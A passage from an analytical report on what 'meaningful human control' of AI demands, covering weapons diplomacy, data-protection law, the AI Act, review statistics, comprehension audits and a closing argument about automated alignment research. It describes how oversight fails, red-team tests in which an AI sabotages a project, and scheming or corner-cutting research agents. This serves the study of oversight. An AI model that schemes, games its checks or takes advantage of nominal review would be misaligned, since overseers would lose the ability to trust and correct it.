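The standard has nonetheless gained content since 2014, when states had agreed on nothing. In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". It requires control and human judgement, and specifies to some extent how people exercise them. Its description of the weapons it covers also became broader. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that the description now depends on what a system is *capable* of, so it might extend to sensors and software that merely could contribute to an attack. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), considers the text thinner than the progress behind it but still sufficient to start negotiations. However, the standard has lost a good deal since June 2026, and the losses came once states had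 to commit themselves to the wording.

On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 of the convention's 128 parties as supporting a binding treaty or open to negotiating one. American and Russian opposition was enough to prevent a mandate to negotiate one. States will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted. The Red Cross repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". After twelve years, no state has a new legal duty to maintain such control.

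### What the American and Chinese leaders wrote down

In the same month, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

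Despite the strict-sounding "always," the Chinese wording doesn't specify which decisions it covers or who must make them, and Bessent's version requires only that someone be involved. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower and clearer principle, that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. It named one decision, so another government could at least say what would violate it, though it included no means of checking compliance. The 2026 statements cover much more, but they give outsiders less to hold either government to.

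### How practice can lower the standard

A standard can also change without diplomats revising its text. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air defence systems, which armed forces have used for decades to detect and shoot down aircraft and missiles. Many of these systems can identify and track targets, rank threats and fire with very little human input. Bode and Watts surveyed the systems' automated functions, then closely examined disasters in which crews had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

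Two of their cases involve the American Patriot missile system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired, killing both men in the aircraft. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In both cases people formally controlled the launch.

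Bode and Watts find that operators repeatedly lacked a full understanding of how the system reached its conclusions, an independent picture of the situation, and enough time to build one. As automation took over the active work, people became supervisors of a process they could seldom question in time. The armed forces still treated this as human control. Bode and Watts argue that designing, training for and operating such systems set an informal norm of what is acceptable, and that this norm gradually fell without a public decision to lower it.

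The accidents show fairly convincingly that an operator's presence can be worth little. They are weaker evidence that the accepted standard fell, because showing that would require comparing it with the control people had before automation. Studying disasters also leaves out the occasions when operators stopped a mistaken attack. The cases differ too, and in one of them more trust in the machine would have helped. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew believed it was descending.

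Still, the study exposes a weakness in one of the better attempts to define the phrase. Horowitz and Scharre derived their conditions from uncontroversial weapons, and campaigners for a ban have often treated defensive systems as an acceptable exception. If control over those systems was already poor, a definition based on them makes poor control the standard.

The same thing could happen in the invented laboratory from nothing worse than growth. Its three reviewers have 60 hours a week and a careful reading takes three hours. If the agents file $N$ reports a week, with $N$ at least 20, the share that the reviewers can read carefully is

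$$\frac{60}{3N} = \frac{20}{N}$$

Suppose a laboratory promises "meaningful" review when it produces 20 reports a week and its reviewers can read them all. At 60 reports a week they can read a third, and at 240 a twelfth. If each year the laboratory takes the previous year's practice as its guide to what "meaningful" means, it will end up leaving 92% of reports unread without anyone having decided that this is acceptable. A competitor looking for the industry's normal practice would then copy it.

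### When a decision is "solely automated"

European data protection law started with wording about as loose as the diplomats'. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right has some exceptions and covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The regulation doesn't define how much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule, so a company might seem able to escape it by having an employee click "confirm".

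The national regulators closed most of this gap in joint guidelines, which they finalised in February 2018. They said that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the computer's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. To count as involved, a person must:

1. have the authority and competence to change the decision;
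2. consider all the relevant data;
3. provide oversight that is meaningful and not "just a token gesture".

The third item repeats the vague adjective, but the first two specify part of what the standard requires. The guidelines also tell companies to record how much humans are involved, and at what stage, when they assess the risks of their data processing.

Two Dutch courts then had to apply the distinction after Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decision, and Uber replied that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's argument in March 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023, describing the human part as little more than "a purely symbolic act" and noting that Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. Critics of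 vague standards would expect courts to reach opposite results from the same article, as these two did. But the higher court could settle the disagreement, and it did so by looking for evidence of the reviewers' expertise as well as their existence.

The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule in December 2023. A bank had relied on an automated score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, when it refused somebody a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a company could avoid the rule by having a person formally make the decision but follow the software's score without really thinking. Something similar could happen in a laboratory where agents choose which results to report and a researcher approves the selection.

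British law has tightened its definition of meaningful human involvement while reducing the situations in which companies need it before making a decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, advises that reviewers must weigh the system's recommendation and be able to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then put the test into statute, so that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers may issue regulations on what qualifies. The Act also allows many more fully automated decisions than before, provided that people can find out about them, contest them and obtain human intervention.

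The standard of "human involvement" clearly became more specific. Under the regulators' test, the 220 signatures in the invented laboratory would almost certainly not count as human involvement, whatever the laboratory had announced. But the rulings don't prove that reviewers across Europe now check decisions more carefully. They concern a small number of companies, and a firm might respond by keeping better records of the same shallow review.

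### Article 14 and the Joint Committee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is an attempt to define more of the standard in advance. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. As appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

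Only one of its rules comes close to an exact procedure. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. An inspector can check whether two people verified a match more easily than whether an overseer is "aware" of a bias.

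Article 14 has no record of use yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Technical standards are supposed to supply more of the detail, and whether the meaning of "effectively" tightens will depend on them and on the first enforcement cases.

In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in a report of 14 September 2026 that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Tom Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power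 to act on that view in the time available.

The committee also recommended that the government create an independent statutory oversight body, require prior approval for high-risk systems, and make evaluation of powerful models compulsory. These recommendations are not law, but if adopted they would matter more than the sentence about the human in the loop. That sentence largely restates what data protection regulators said in 2018, and the new body could apply it outside data protection.

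### Green's objection to human oversight policies

A standard could become much more detailed and still require something that people can't do. Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that this had already happened. Green examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms and found three approaches: some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some require human input to be "meaningful". Green then compared what these policies require of people with research on how people use algorithms.

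People tend to defer to automated advice even when it is wrong. When they overrule it, they often do so in the wrong cases, which can make decisions less accurate or less fair. Explanations of how an algorithm works don't reliably improve people's judgement and can increase misplaced trust. A reviewer may therefore have the authority, information and time that a policy requires and still fail to catch the errors.

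Second, Green argues that such policies legitimise faulty systems. An agency can weaken objections to a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its output. If the official can't correct the algorithm, the policy shields it from criticism without protecting the public. The policy also shifts blame from the people who bought the system to the person operating it. The equivalent for an AI company would be to answer doubts about research by unreliable agents with an assurance that a scientist reviews everything.

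Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need approval to proceed.

The survey covers policy texts and doesn't measure how agencies carried them out. Much of the research behind it concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check at the time. A research reviewer can often rerun the code or test a model on new data. Green's pessimism is therefore less compelling for research with a clear test, but it may apply fully to conclusions that depend on judgement.

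Later work has mostly accepted the problem and tried to be more specific. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, distinguishes the jobs that a person in an automated system might do, such as correcting errors, justifying decisions, slowing the process down or taking responsibility. A policy should specify which of these jobs the person is meant to do, since someone who is good at one may be useless at another. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) puts less weight on the individual overseer, who may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Laux wants institutions that assume this and check the overseers too.

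These replies improve the design of oversight, but don't supply the evidence that Green asked for. Article 14 intends to make reviewers aware of a bias, but their awareness doesn't show that they overcome it. Few laws have yet adopted the part of Green's proposal that demands evidence before use.

### What gave the standards content

The standards that became more specific in use differed from the others in how they were interpreted and enforced, not in how well they were originally worded. "Solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, was at least as easy to evade as "meaningful".

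| Standard | Who can settle its meaning | Who can force the question | Who has to produce evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control in the weapons talks | All member states, by consensus | Nobody | Nobody |
| Human control of air defence | The armed forces that use the systems | Investigators, after a disaster | Nobody beforehand |
| Human involvement in data protection law | Regulators and courts | The person affected by the decision | The company |
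| Article 14 | Regulators, courts and standards bodies, once it applies | Regulators | The developer |
| Human review of AI research | The company | Nobody outside, in most cases | The company, if it chooses |

In data protection, a regulator supplied the first interpretation and didn't need the agreement of the companies it regulates, whereas in Geneva the states with the most to lose from a strict definition could veto it. Courts then added decisions in particular cases, which is how Crootof expected "meaningful human control" to acquire its meaning. But they could do so only because a driver had lost work and a borrower had lost a loan, and each had a legal right to complain. Uber's duty to produce evidence mattered because the company knew far more about its review team than the drivers did. If the drivers had needed to prove that the review was a formality, they would probably have lost.

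A company that can't show real human involvement comes under Article 22 and may have acted unlawfully, whereas a state that exercises too little control under the September 2026 text breaches no new obligation.

Only parts of this system cover research inside AI companies. Article 22 doesn't apply to accepting an experiment's result, because that isn't a decision about a particular person. The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development on AI systems before they reach the market. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) comes closer by requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send summaries of their assessments to the state. This gives the state some information about the agents a company uses for research, and it can fine companies that break the rules. But the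 law doesn't set a standard for what a human reviewer must understand or check.

A court is unlikely to fill the gap soon. If a flawed safety result leads to a harmful model two years later, the people harmed may not know that the result existed or who signed it. The closest equivalent to Uber's drivers may be the company's own staff, particularly teams that have to build on a result and want to know whether anybody checked it. They can ask, but they have no right to an answer from somebody independent of the company.

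Anthropic has published measurements of its oversight and let METR examine internal data, though it kept the right to redact. No army ever gave the weapons talks this much evidence. But the disclosure is voluntary, and a company can stop publishing a measurement when the figures become embarrassing. If "meaningful human control" became the industry's standard now, its meaning would therefore develop under conditions more like those of air defence than those of data protection. A laboratory could improve those conditions by letting an outside body decide which reviews count, and by treating any result without evidence of a real review as unreviewed.

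## Can a reviewer with influence be told from one who only signs?

To decide which reviews count, an outside body would have to measure influence, meaning how much a reviewer's judgement changes what the laboratory accepts, corrects or stops. Signatures are not enough, because nominal reviewers sign too. A rule could then require a certain amount of influence, which would partly define "meaningful". No leading AI company seems to have published such a measurement. Most of the evidence so far concerns attention, which is easier to observe. Attention is necessary for much useful influence but does not guarantee any.

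### Comments on code since 2024

Bodkin and colleagues measured attention in public software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers propose changes to shared code and colleagues can comment on individual lines before a change is accepted, or merged. Their sample covers 224 organisations that develop AI and includes between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use. To find changes written with AI, they searched for traces left by coding tools, such as a standard footer. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of proposed changes had such traces.

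The last two rows of the table follow from their monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no detected AI use | June 2026, detected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, in reviewed changes | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average length of a reviewed change, in lines | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

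Someone still reviews nearly 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, about as many as before. But comments per thousand lines have fallen to 46% of the early 2024 level for those changes, and to 36% for changes with detected AI use. A laboratory that reported only its review rate would miss this drop in comments.

The fall is smaller when measured per change. Reviewers write about a quarter fewer comments on each change, and the rest of the decline comes from changes having become much longer. Whether reviewers are paying less attention depends on what the extra lines are. If they are new logic, a reviewer who writes the same number of comments as before is probably checking less of it. If they are generated files or files copied from another project, nobody needed to read them closely, and the study counts those lines too.

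The most heavily automated accounts get the least review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 changes in at least one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. Some of that decline comes from new projects entering the sample, since the June figure was 44% in projects active throughout.

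The study has other limits. A reviewer can read carefully and find nothing to comment on, or an automatic checker may already have dealt with the small problems. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the group with "no detected AI use" certainly includes some AI-written code. The projects are public, and companies may review their internal code differently. Above all, the study doesn't measure how many errors got through. Bodkin and colleagues describe the decline as "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems about right.

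### Accounts from inside the companies

Statements by staff suggest the same. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third step, where people manage agents by exception. He said the company was pushing towards the fourth step, where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

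These are remarks by a few people, and those who have stopped reading code may be more inclined to mention it than those who haven't. Google reports more human involvement. The company says human developers review the code its AI generates, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious in an interview a few weeks later, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

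The 88% is good evidence that people at Google DeepMind are still involved in the process. It doesn't contradict the staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, though, because a developer can steer a change without reading it, for example by telling an agent "it still crashes, try again." Bodkin and colleagues make the same point about the intervention rates that OpenAI and Anthropic publish: a person who intervenes may have understood the code or may only have seen that the output was wrong.

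### Abilities that reviewers may lose

A laboratory could order its reviewers to read more as their attention thins, but this would help only if they could still follow what they read. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, Shen and Tamkin ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average didn't make them significantly faster. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues similarly found that essay writers who relied on a language model remembered less of their text and felt less ownership of it.

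A reviewer has to read and debug, but these experiments tested people who were learning or writing something new, and an experienced researcher might keep old skills for years. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more generally that extended use of AI wears down the mental abilities that reliable oversight requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on earlier work about automation and adds no experiment on AI researchers. They propose treating the needs of overseers as seriously as the capabilities of the agents, both in the design of tools and in how organisations arrange work.

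Lost ability is a different problem from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little checking. Mosier and colleagues reported in 1996 that people who saw themselves as accountable for a decision checked more and showed less of this bias. Requiring a signature might therefore help by making the reviewer feel responsible, but it can't restore lost knowledge or give the reviewer more time.

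Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, build on this difference. Automation bias concerns how somebody behaves when making a decision, whereas they are interested in whether that person could still take charge if something went wrong. They call the minimum understanding that this requires the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. A person above it has three capacities:

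- **Verification.** They can find unsupported steps and contradictions in an output that reads well.
- **Reconstruction.** They can rebuild the reasoning behind the work under time pressure, without an AI-written summary.
- **Boundary awareness.** They can recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stop or refer the matter to somebody else.

Strength in one capacity doesn't make up for weakness in another. A laboratory would test the person on all three without AI assistance. For software, Lin and colleagues suggest asking the person to diagnose a planted bug or explain which properties of the program must always hold. Debugging only by handing the problem back to the AI is one sign that someone is below the threshold.

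They also claim that oversight collapses suddenly once understanding falls below a threshold, because AI makes up for the missing knowledge until an unusual failure occurs. This is plausible, but they don't measure it or give a number for the threshold. If understanding declines smoothly, the threshold would be a convention, like the pass mark in a driving test. It could still work well enough if somebody set it and gave the test.

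More explanation from the AI won't necessarily help a reviewer meet the threshold. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats human comprehension as the cognitive basis of meaningful human control, but warns that too much explanatory detail can overwhelm people until they give up and follow the advice blindly. Lin and colleagues add that checks on understanding can also become less effective. People learn to answer them with stock phrases when an organisation rewards volume, and they verify less when the explanations are written to persuade. If a role prevents its holder from meeting the threshold, Lin and colleagues think the organisation should redesign the work, narrow the role or move the responsibility to someone who can fulfil it.

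### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a threshold into a procedure with consequences. A comprehension audit is an oral examination, run by independent auditors, of whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. They compare it to a thesis defence. It goes as follows:

1. **The auditors choose a contribution.** This is a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a new training recipe. It may comprise hundreds of agent runs. The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a sharp fall in review comments.
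2. **They prepare without telling anyone responsible.** They read the code, results and decision records, and look for evidence of what people understood when they approved the work.
3. **They give short notice.** The team learns of the audit only when the meeting is being arranged, and has too little time to make up for what it doesn't know. If the meeting doesn't take place by the deadline, the work goes on hold.
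4. **They question the team for up to about 90 minutes.** The team may use software, including AI, to find and display its work but not to analyse it or compose answers. At least one person must be able to answer for each important aspect.
5. **They grade the answers.** The team needs deep understanding of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. It doesn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, which often nobody can. The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure.
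6. **A failure halts what depends on the work.** The company must pause any release that relies on the contribution, including internal use, until the team has repaired the gap and the auditors have checked. Repeated failures cost the whole unit its permission to release anything. The team can appeal, but the halt stays in force meanwhile.

A fictional case in the paper illustrates the value of follow-up questions. A team has built a program that tries many training configurations and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Its leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if a run stops early, the leader answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median score of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody present knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit,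 even though colleagues had reviewed every change to the program and all its routine statistics looked healthy.

In a second invented case, an engineer got an odd test result, repeated the test, and reported the normal result from the second run. The auditors find the reasoning wrong, since a second run with a different random seed doesn't justify discarding the first. But the engineer can explain what happened and sees the error when questioned, so the team passes with recommendations. Bodkin and colleagues deliberately don't fail teams for bad scientific judgement, because that would give people a reason to hide it.

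The second case also shows the limit of what an audit can establish about influence. A researcher may understand a contribution completely but have had no power to change it, or may have made the wrong call despite understanding it. Passing the audit shows that a reviewer understood the work, which is one of the things influence requires. Failing is more informative, because a person who can't explain a report almost certainly didn't judge it.

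Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) make a related proposal for the managers and executives who decide whether to train or release a system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they propose that each decision-maker complete a "personal understanding statement", a short argument that they understand enough to make a particular decision. Decision-makers would support this argument by showing that they can explain the case for safety, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. That list is the most attractive part, since ordinary sign-off gives people no reason to admit ignorance. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for a fictional robotics company and devised tests, but have not yet given them to any decision-maker.

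### How many audits are enough

Suppose a fraction $f$ of a laboratory's contributions would fail an audit. As in the certification test for research agents, $n$ random checks all come out clean with probability $(1-f)^n$, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

To make this at least $D$, the auditors need

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-D)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

With $f = 10\%$ and $D = 90\%$, the right-hand side is $2.303/0.105 \approx 21.9$, so 22 audits are needed. The chance of finding a failure is 89.1% with 21 audits and 90.2% with 22. Bodkin and colleagues calculate the other combinations in the same way.

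| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

In the invented laboratory, 220 of the week's 240 reports have a reviewer who barely looked at them, so $f$ is about 92%. A single random audit would probably expose this, and two would do so with probability above 99%. Random audits can therefore catch widespread nominal review with little effort. They are much less efficient at finding occasional cases, which is why Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors follow warning signs.

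The formula holds only if auditors recognise every lack of understanding. If they miss three in ten cases, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 7%, and the number of audits needed for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure rises from 22 to 32. Finding one failure also reveals little about how common failures are. If 22 audits find one failure, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 23%. A regulator who wanted to enforce a maximum rate would therefore need many more audits than one who only wanted to know whether failures occur.

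### Objections to the audits

No one has reported a pilot of comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that their grading rules are immature. They propose a first trial of 22 audits, which would take two full-time auditors about three months. They estimate that it would need roughly 1,000 hours from auditors, or about 45 for each contribution, and 150 hours from the laboratory's staff. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford that, but few people are qualified to question its researchers.

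A trial can test whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time, as they should. But if every team passes, either the staff understand their work or the audit can't detect that they don't. Bodkin and colleagues admit that the pilot couldn't distinguish these two explanations. It could if the organisers included some people who had deliberately not studied the work they were defending, and checked that they failed.

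One objection is that auditors may depend on the laboratory for income or access and so avoid failing anyone. Bodkin and colleagues propose in response independent review boards, rotation and, in the strongest version, a law preventing the laboratory from choosing its auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to employees'. Neither commitment includes testing what the staff understand, but the access would make such tests possible.

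Teams might also cram. Short notice and unpredictable follow-up questions should make that hard, and auditors are supposed to check whether researchers understood the work when it was approved. This safeguard seems weaker in practice, because a bright researcher could learn a lot about one experiment in two free evenings, and auditors can't easily tell when someone learned something. But a researcher who crams does end up understanding the work before the auditors decide whether to halt it.

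Audits could create new scapegoats, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. Bodkin and colleagues want the process to be blameless, with responsibility shared by the team and no effect on performance reviews, but colleagues will still know whose answers delayed a release. A failed audit also makes a senior executive responsible for the repair, which is a more convincing protection. In the invented laboratory, that executive would be someone who can change the reviewers' hours.

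The objection that matters most to AI companies is probably that people needn't understand the work if other AI systems can check it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, and that human understanding should remain a requirement until somebody makes a strong case for safety without it. This is a claim about the burden of proof, and its weakness is that they haven't shown human understanding to be adequate either. Still, the reply justifies keeping people involved while the evidence on both sides is poor.

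### Following the errors that got through

Audits examine the reviewer. Chan and colleagues propose to examine the results, through what they call oversight effectiveness retrospectives. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and record for each item:

- whether a person reviewed it, how thoroughly, and with how much help from AI;
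- what defects it turned out to have, and how serious they were;
- whether somebody found each defect during review, between review and use, or only afterwards.

The company could then compare the errors reviewers missed at a glance with those they missed in a detailed check. This would measure influence better than any count of comments. If reviewed work contains as many serious defects as unreviewed work, the reviewers are changing nothing that matters.

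The comparison is fair only if the two kinds of work were equally risky before review. Laboratories tend to review their most difficult projects most carefully, which could make careful review look useless or even harmful. A laboratory could avoid this by choosing at random which reports get a full reading. Chan and colleagues also note that reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, that some defects surface years later, and that companies would dislike publishing the results. They rate the method as requiring the most effort of all their oversight measures.

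They also suggest quicker but less direct measures. Software could record how much time researchers spend reviewing AI output. A survey after each major decision could ask whether staff adopted an AI system's recommendation without significant changes. In red-teaming experiments, a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage a test project and count how often its oversight caught the attempt. Bodkin and colleagues object that such measures don't come with a level at which research must stop, and that retrospectives find problems late. Both criticisms are fair, but an audit can't replace a retrospective, because only a retrospective could reveal that reviewers who pass every audit still let bad results through.

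### What a signature is worth

To calculate the value of a signature in the invented laboratory, suppose that 5% of its 240 weekly reports, or 12, are seriously wrong. A 15-minute skim catches 10% of serious errors, and a careful three-hour reading catches 60%. Reviewers never reject a sound report. The three reviewers have 60 hours a week between them, enough to skim every report or to read 20 carefully.

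If $p$ is the share of reports that are wrong and $d$ the share of errors that a review catches, the share of *signed* reports that are wrong is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Dividing the number of wrong reports that get through by the number of all reports that get through gives $0.045/0.995$, or 4.5%, for skimming and $0.02/0.97$, or 2.1%, for careful reading.

| Average week | Skim all 240 | Read 20 at random and leave 220 unsigned |
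|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Reports signed | 238.8 | 19.4 |
| Wrong reports among those signed | 10.8 (4.5%) | 0.4 (2.1%) |
| Reports openly unreviewed | 0 | 220, of which 11 are wrong |

Skimming catches twice as many errors as careful reading. If the laboratory is going to use all its reports regardless, it should skim, because skimming leaves 10.8 wrong results in use, slightly fewer than the 11.4 left by careful reading. Someone who cares only about that total can reasonably consider careful reading excessive.

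A colleague who wants to build on one particular report cares instead about the chance that it is wrong, which is 5% before any review. A skimmer's signature lowers that to 4.5%, too small a change to help much, while a careful reader's lowers it to 2.1%. Leaving 220 reports unsigned is also useful, because people know to check those before relying on them. After skimming, all the reports look equally safe, so nobody knows which ones to check.

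The better policy therefore depends on what the laboratory does with unsigned work. If the laboratory bans its use, only 0.4 wrong reports a week go into use instead of 10.8, but it also gives up 209 sound ones. That is a large loss for routine findings, but it may be acceptable for a result that will shape the next model's training. Picking the 20 at random is wasteful in any case. If warning signs let the reviewers choose 20 reports of which more than 10% are wrong, careful reading also catches more errors in total than skimming.

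An inspector couldn't tell these reviewers apart by their approval rates. Skimmers reject about 0.5% of reports and careful readers about 3%. In a given week, the skimmers have a 30% chance of rejecting nothing, while the careful readers have a 54% chance because they see so few reports. An inspector who treated a week without rejections as a sign of nominal review would therefore suspect the careful readers more often. Chan and colleagues' retrospective would eventually separate the two groups, but it would need between 800 and 900 signed reports from each for a good chance of detecting the difference. The careful readers sign under 20 reports a week, so collecting enough of theirs would take about ten months.

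Testing reviewers with planted errors would be faster. Suppose an outside body slips ten seriously flawed reports into each reviewer's work over a few months, withdraws them before anybody can use them, and requires the reviewer to catch at least four. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would fail about 5% of the time, and one who catches 10% would pass about 1% of the time. A reviewer who signs everything unread couldn't pass. The regulator could then replace "meaningful" with a required catch rate for each use of a report, which laboratories could dispute.

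The test must measure more than influence. A reviewer who rejected a tenth of all reports by drawing lots would stop 24 a week, but 5% of the remainder would still be wrong, so the inspector must also count rejections of sound reports. The inspector must also follow what happens after a rejection, since catching an error changes nothing if managers routinely overrule the reviewer. Even then, the score covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and a careful reviewer could score well but miss flaws that neither the reviewer nor the inspector knows how to recognize.

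## Would real human influence make automated alignment research trustworthy?

Suppose the invented laboratory hires the 33 extra reviewers it needs. All 36 have passed comprehension audits and caught enough planted errors. They read all 240 weekly reports carefully, and no manager overrules them. The laboratory would then have what almost anyone would call meaningful human control, but it could still be badly wrong about whether its next model is safe, because some mistakes get past competent people who are trying hard to find them. If alignment research contains many such mistakes, even honestly meeting the standard would reassure people more than the laboratory's research deserved.

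### A safety estimate built from many judgements

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for this worry in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. They consider a plan in which AI agents do alignment research on their successors, those successors do the same for the next generation, and people hand over more of the work each time. Before the plan starts, people confirm that the first agents are not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

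At each step the research has to produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate, built from all the available research, of how likely it is that the next AI system is safe. For the agents of generation $N$, Bowkis and colleagues define it as

$$P(\text{Agent } N+1 \text{ is not scheming} \mid \text{evidence})$$

The estimate has to show low risk and be calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the systems given a 99% chance of being safe should be safe. A system that passes helps assess the next one, so mistakes can carry forward. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

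The argument then runs as follows:

1. Producing the assessment involves *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
2. People make errors on these tasks that other people don't notice, and agents trained on human approval will too.
3. The agents' errors will probably be harder to notice than human ones.
4. In most sciences later work exposes such errors. In alignment, the laboratory may release a dangerous system before that happens.

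None of these steps requires a deceptive agent. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that agents sabotage the research, and the possibility that nobody finds a solution and everybody knows it. Their agents may cut corners to get a good score, but they have no secret plan. Proving that the research agents weren't scheming would therefore not refute the argument.

### Tasks on which careful people go wrong

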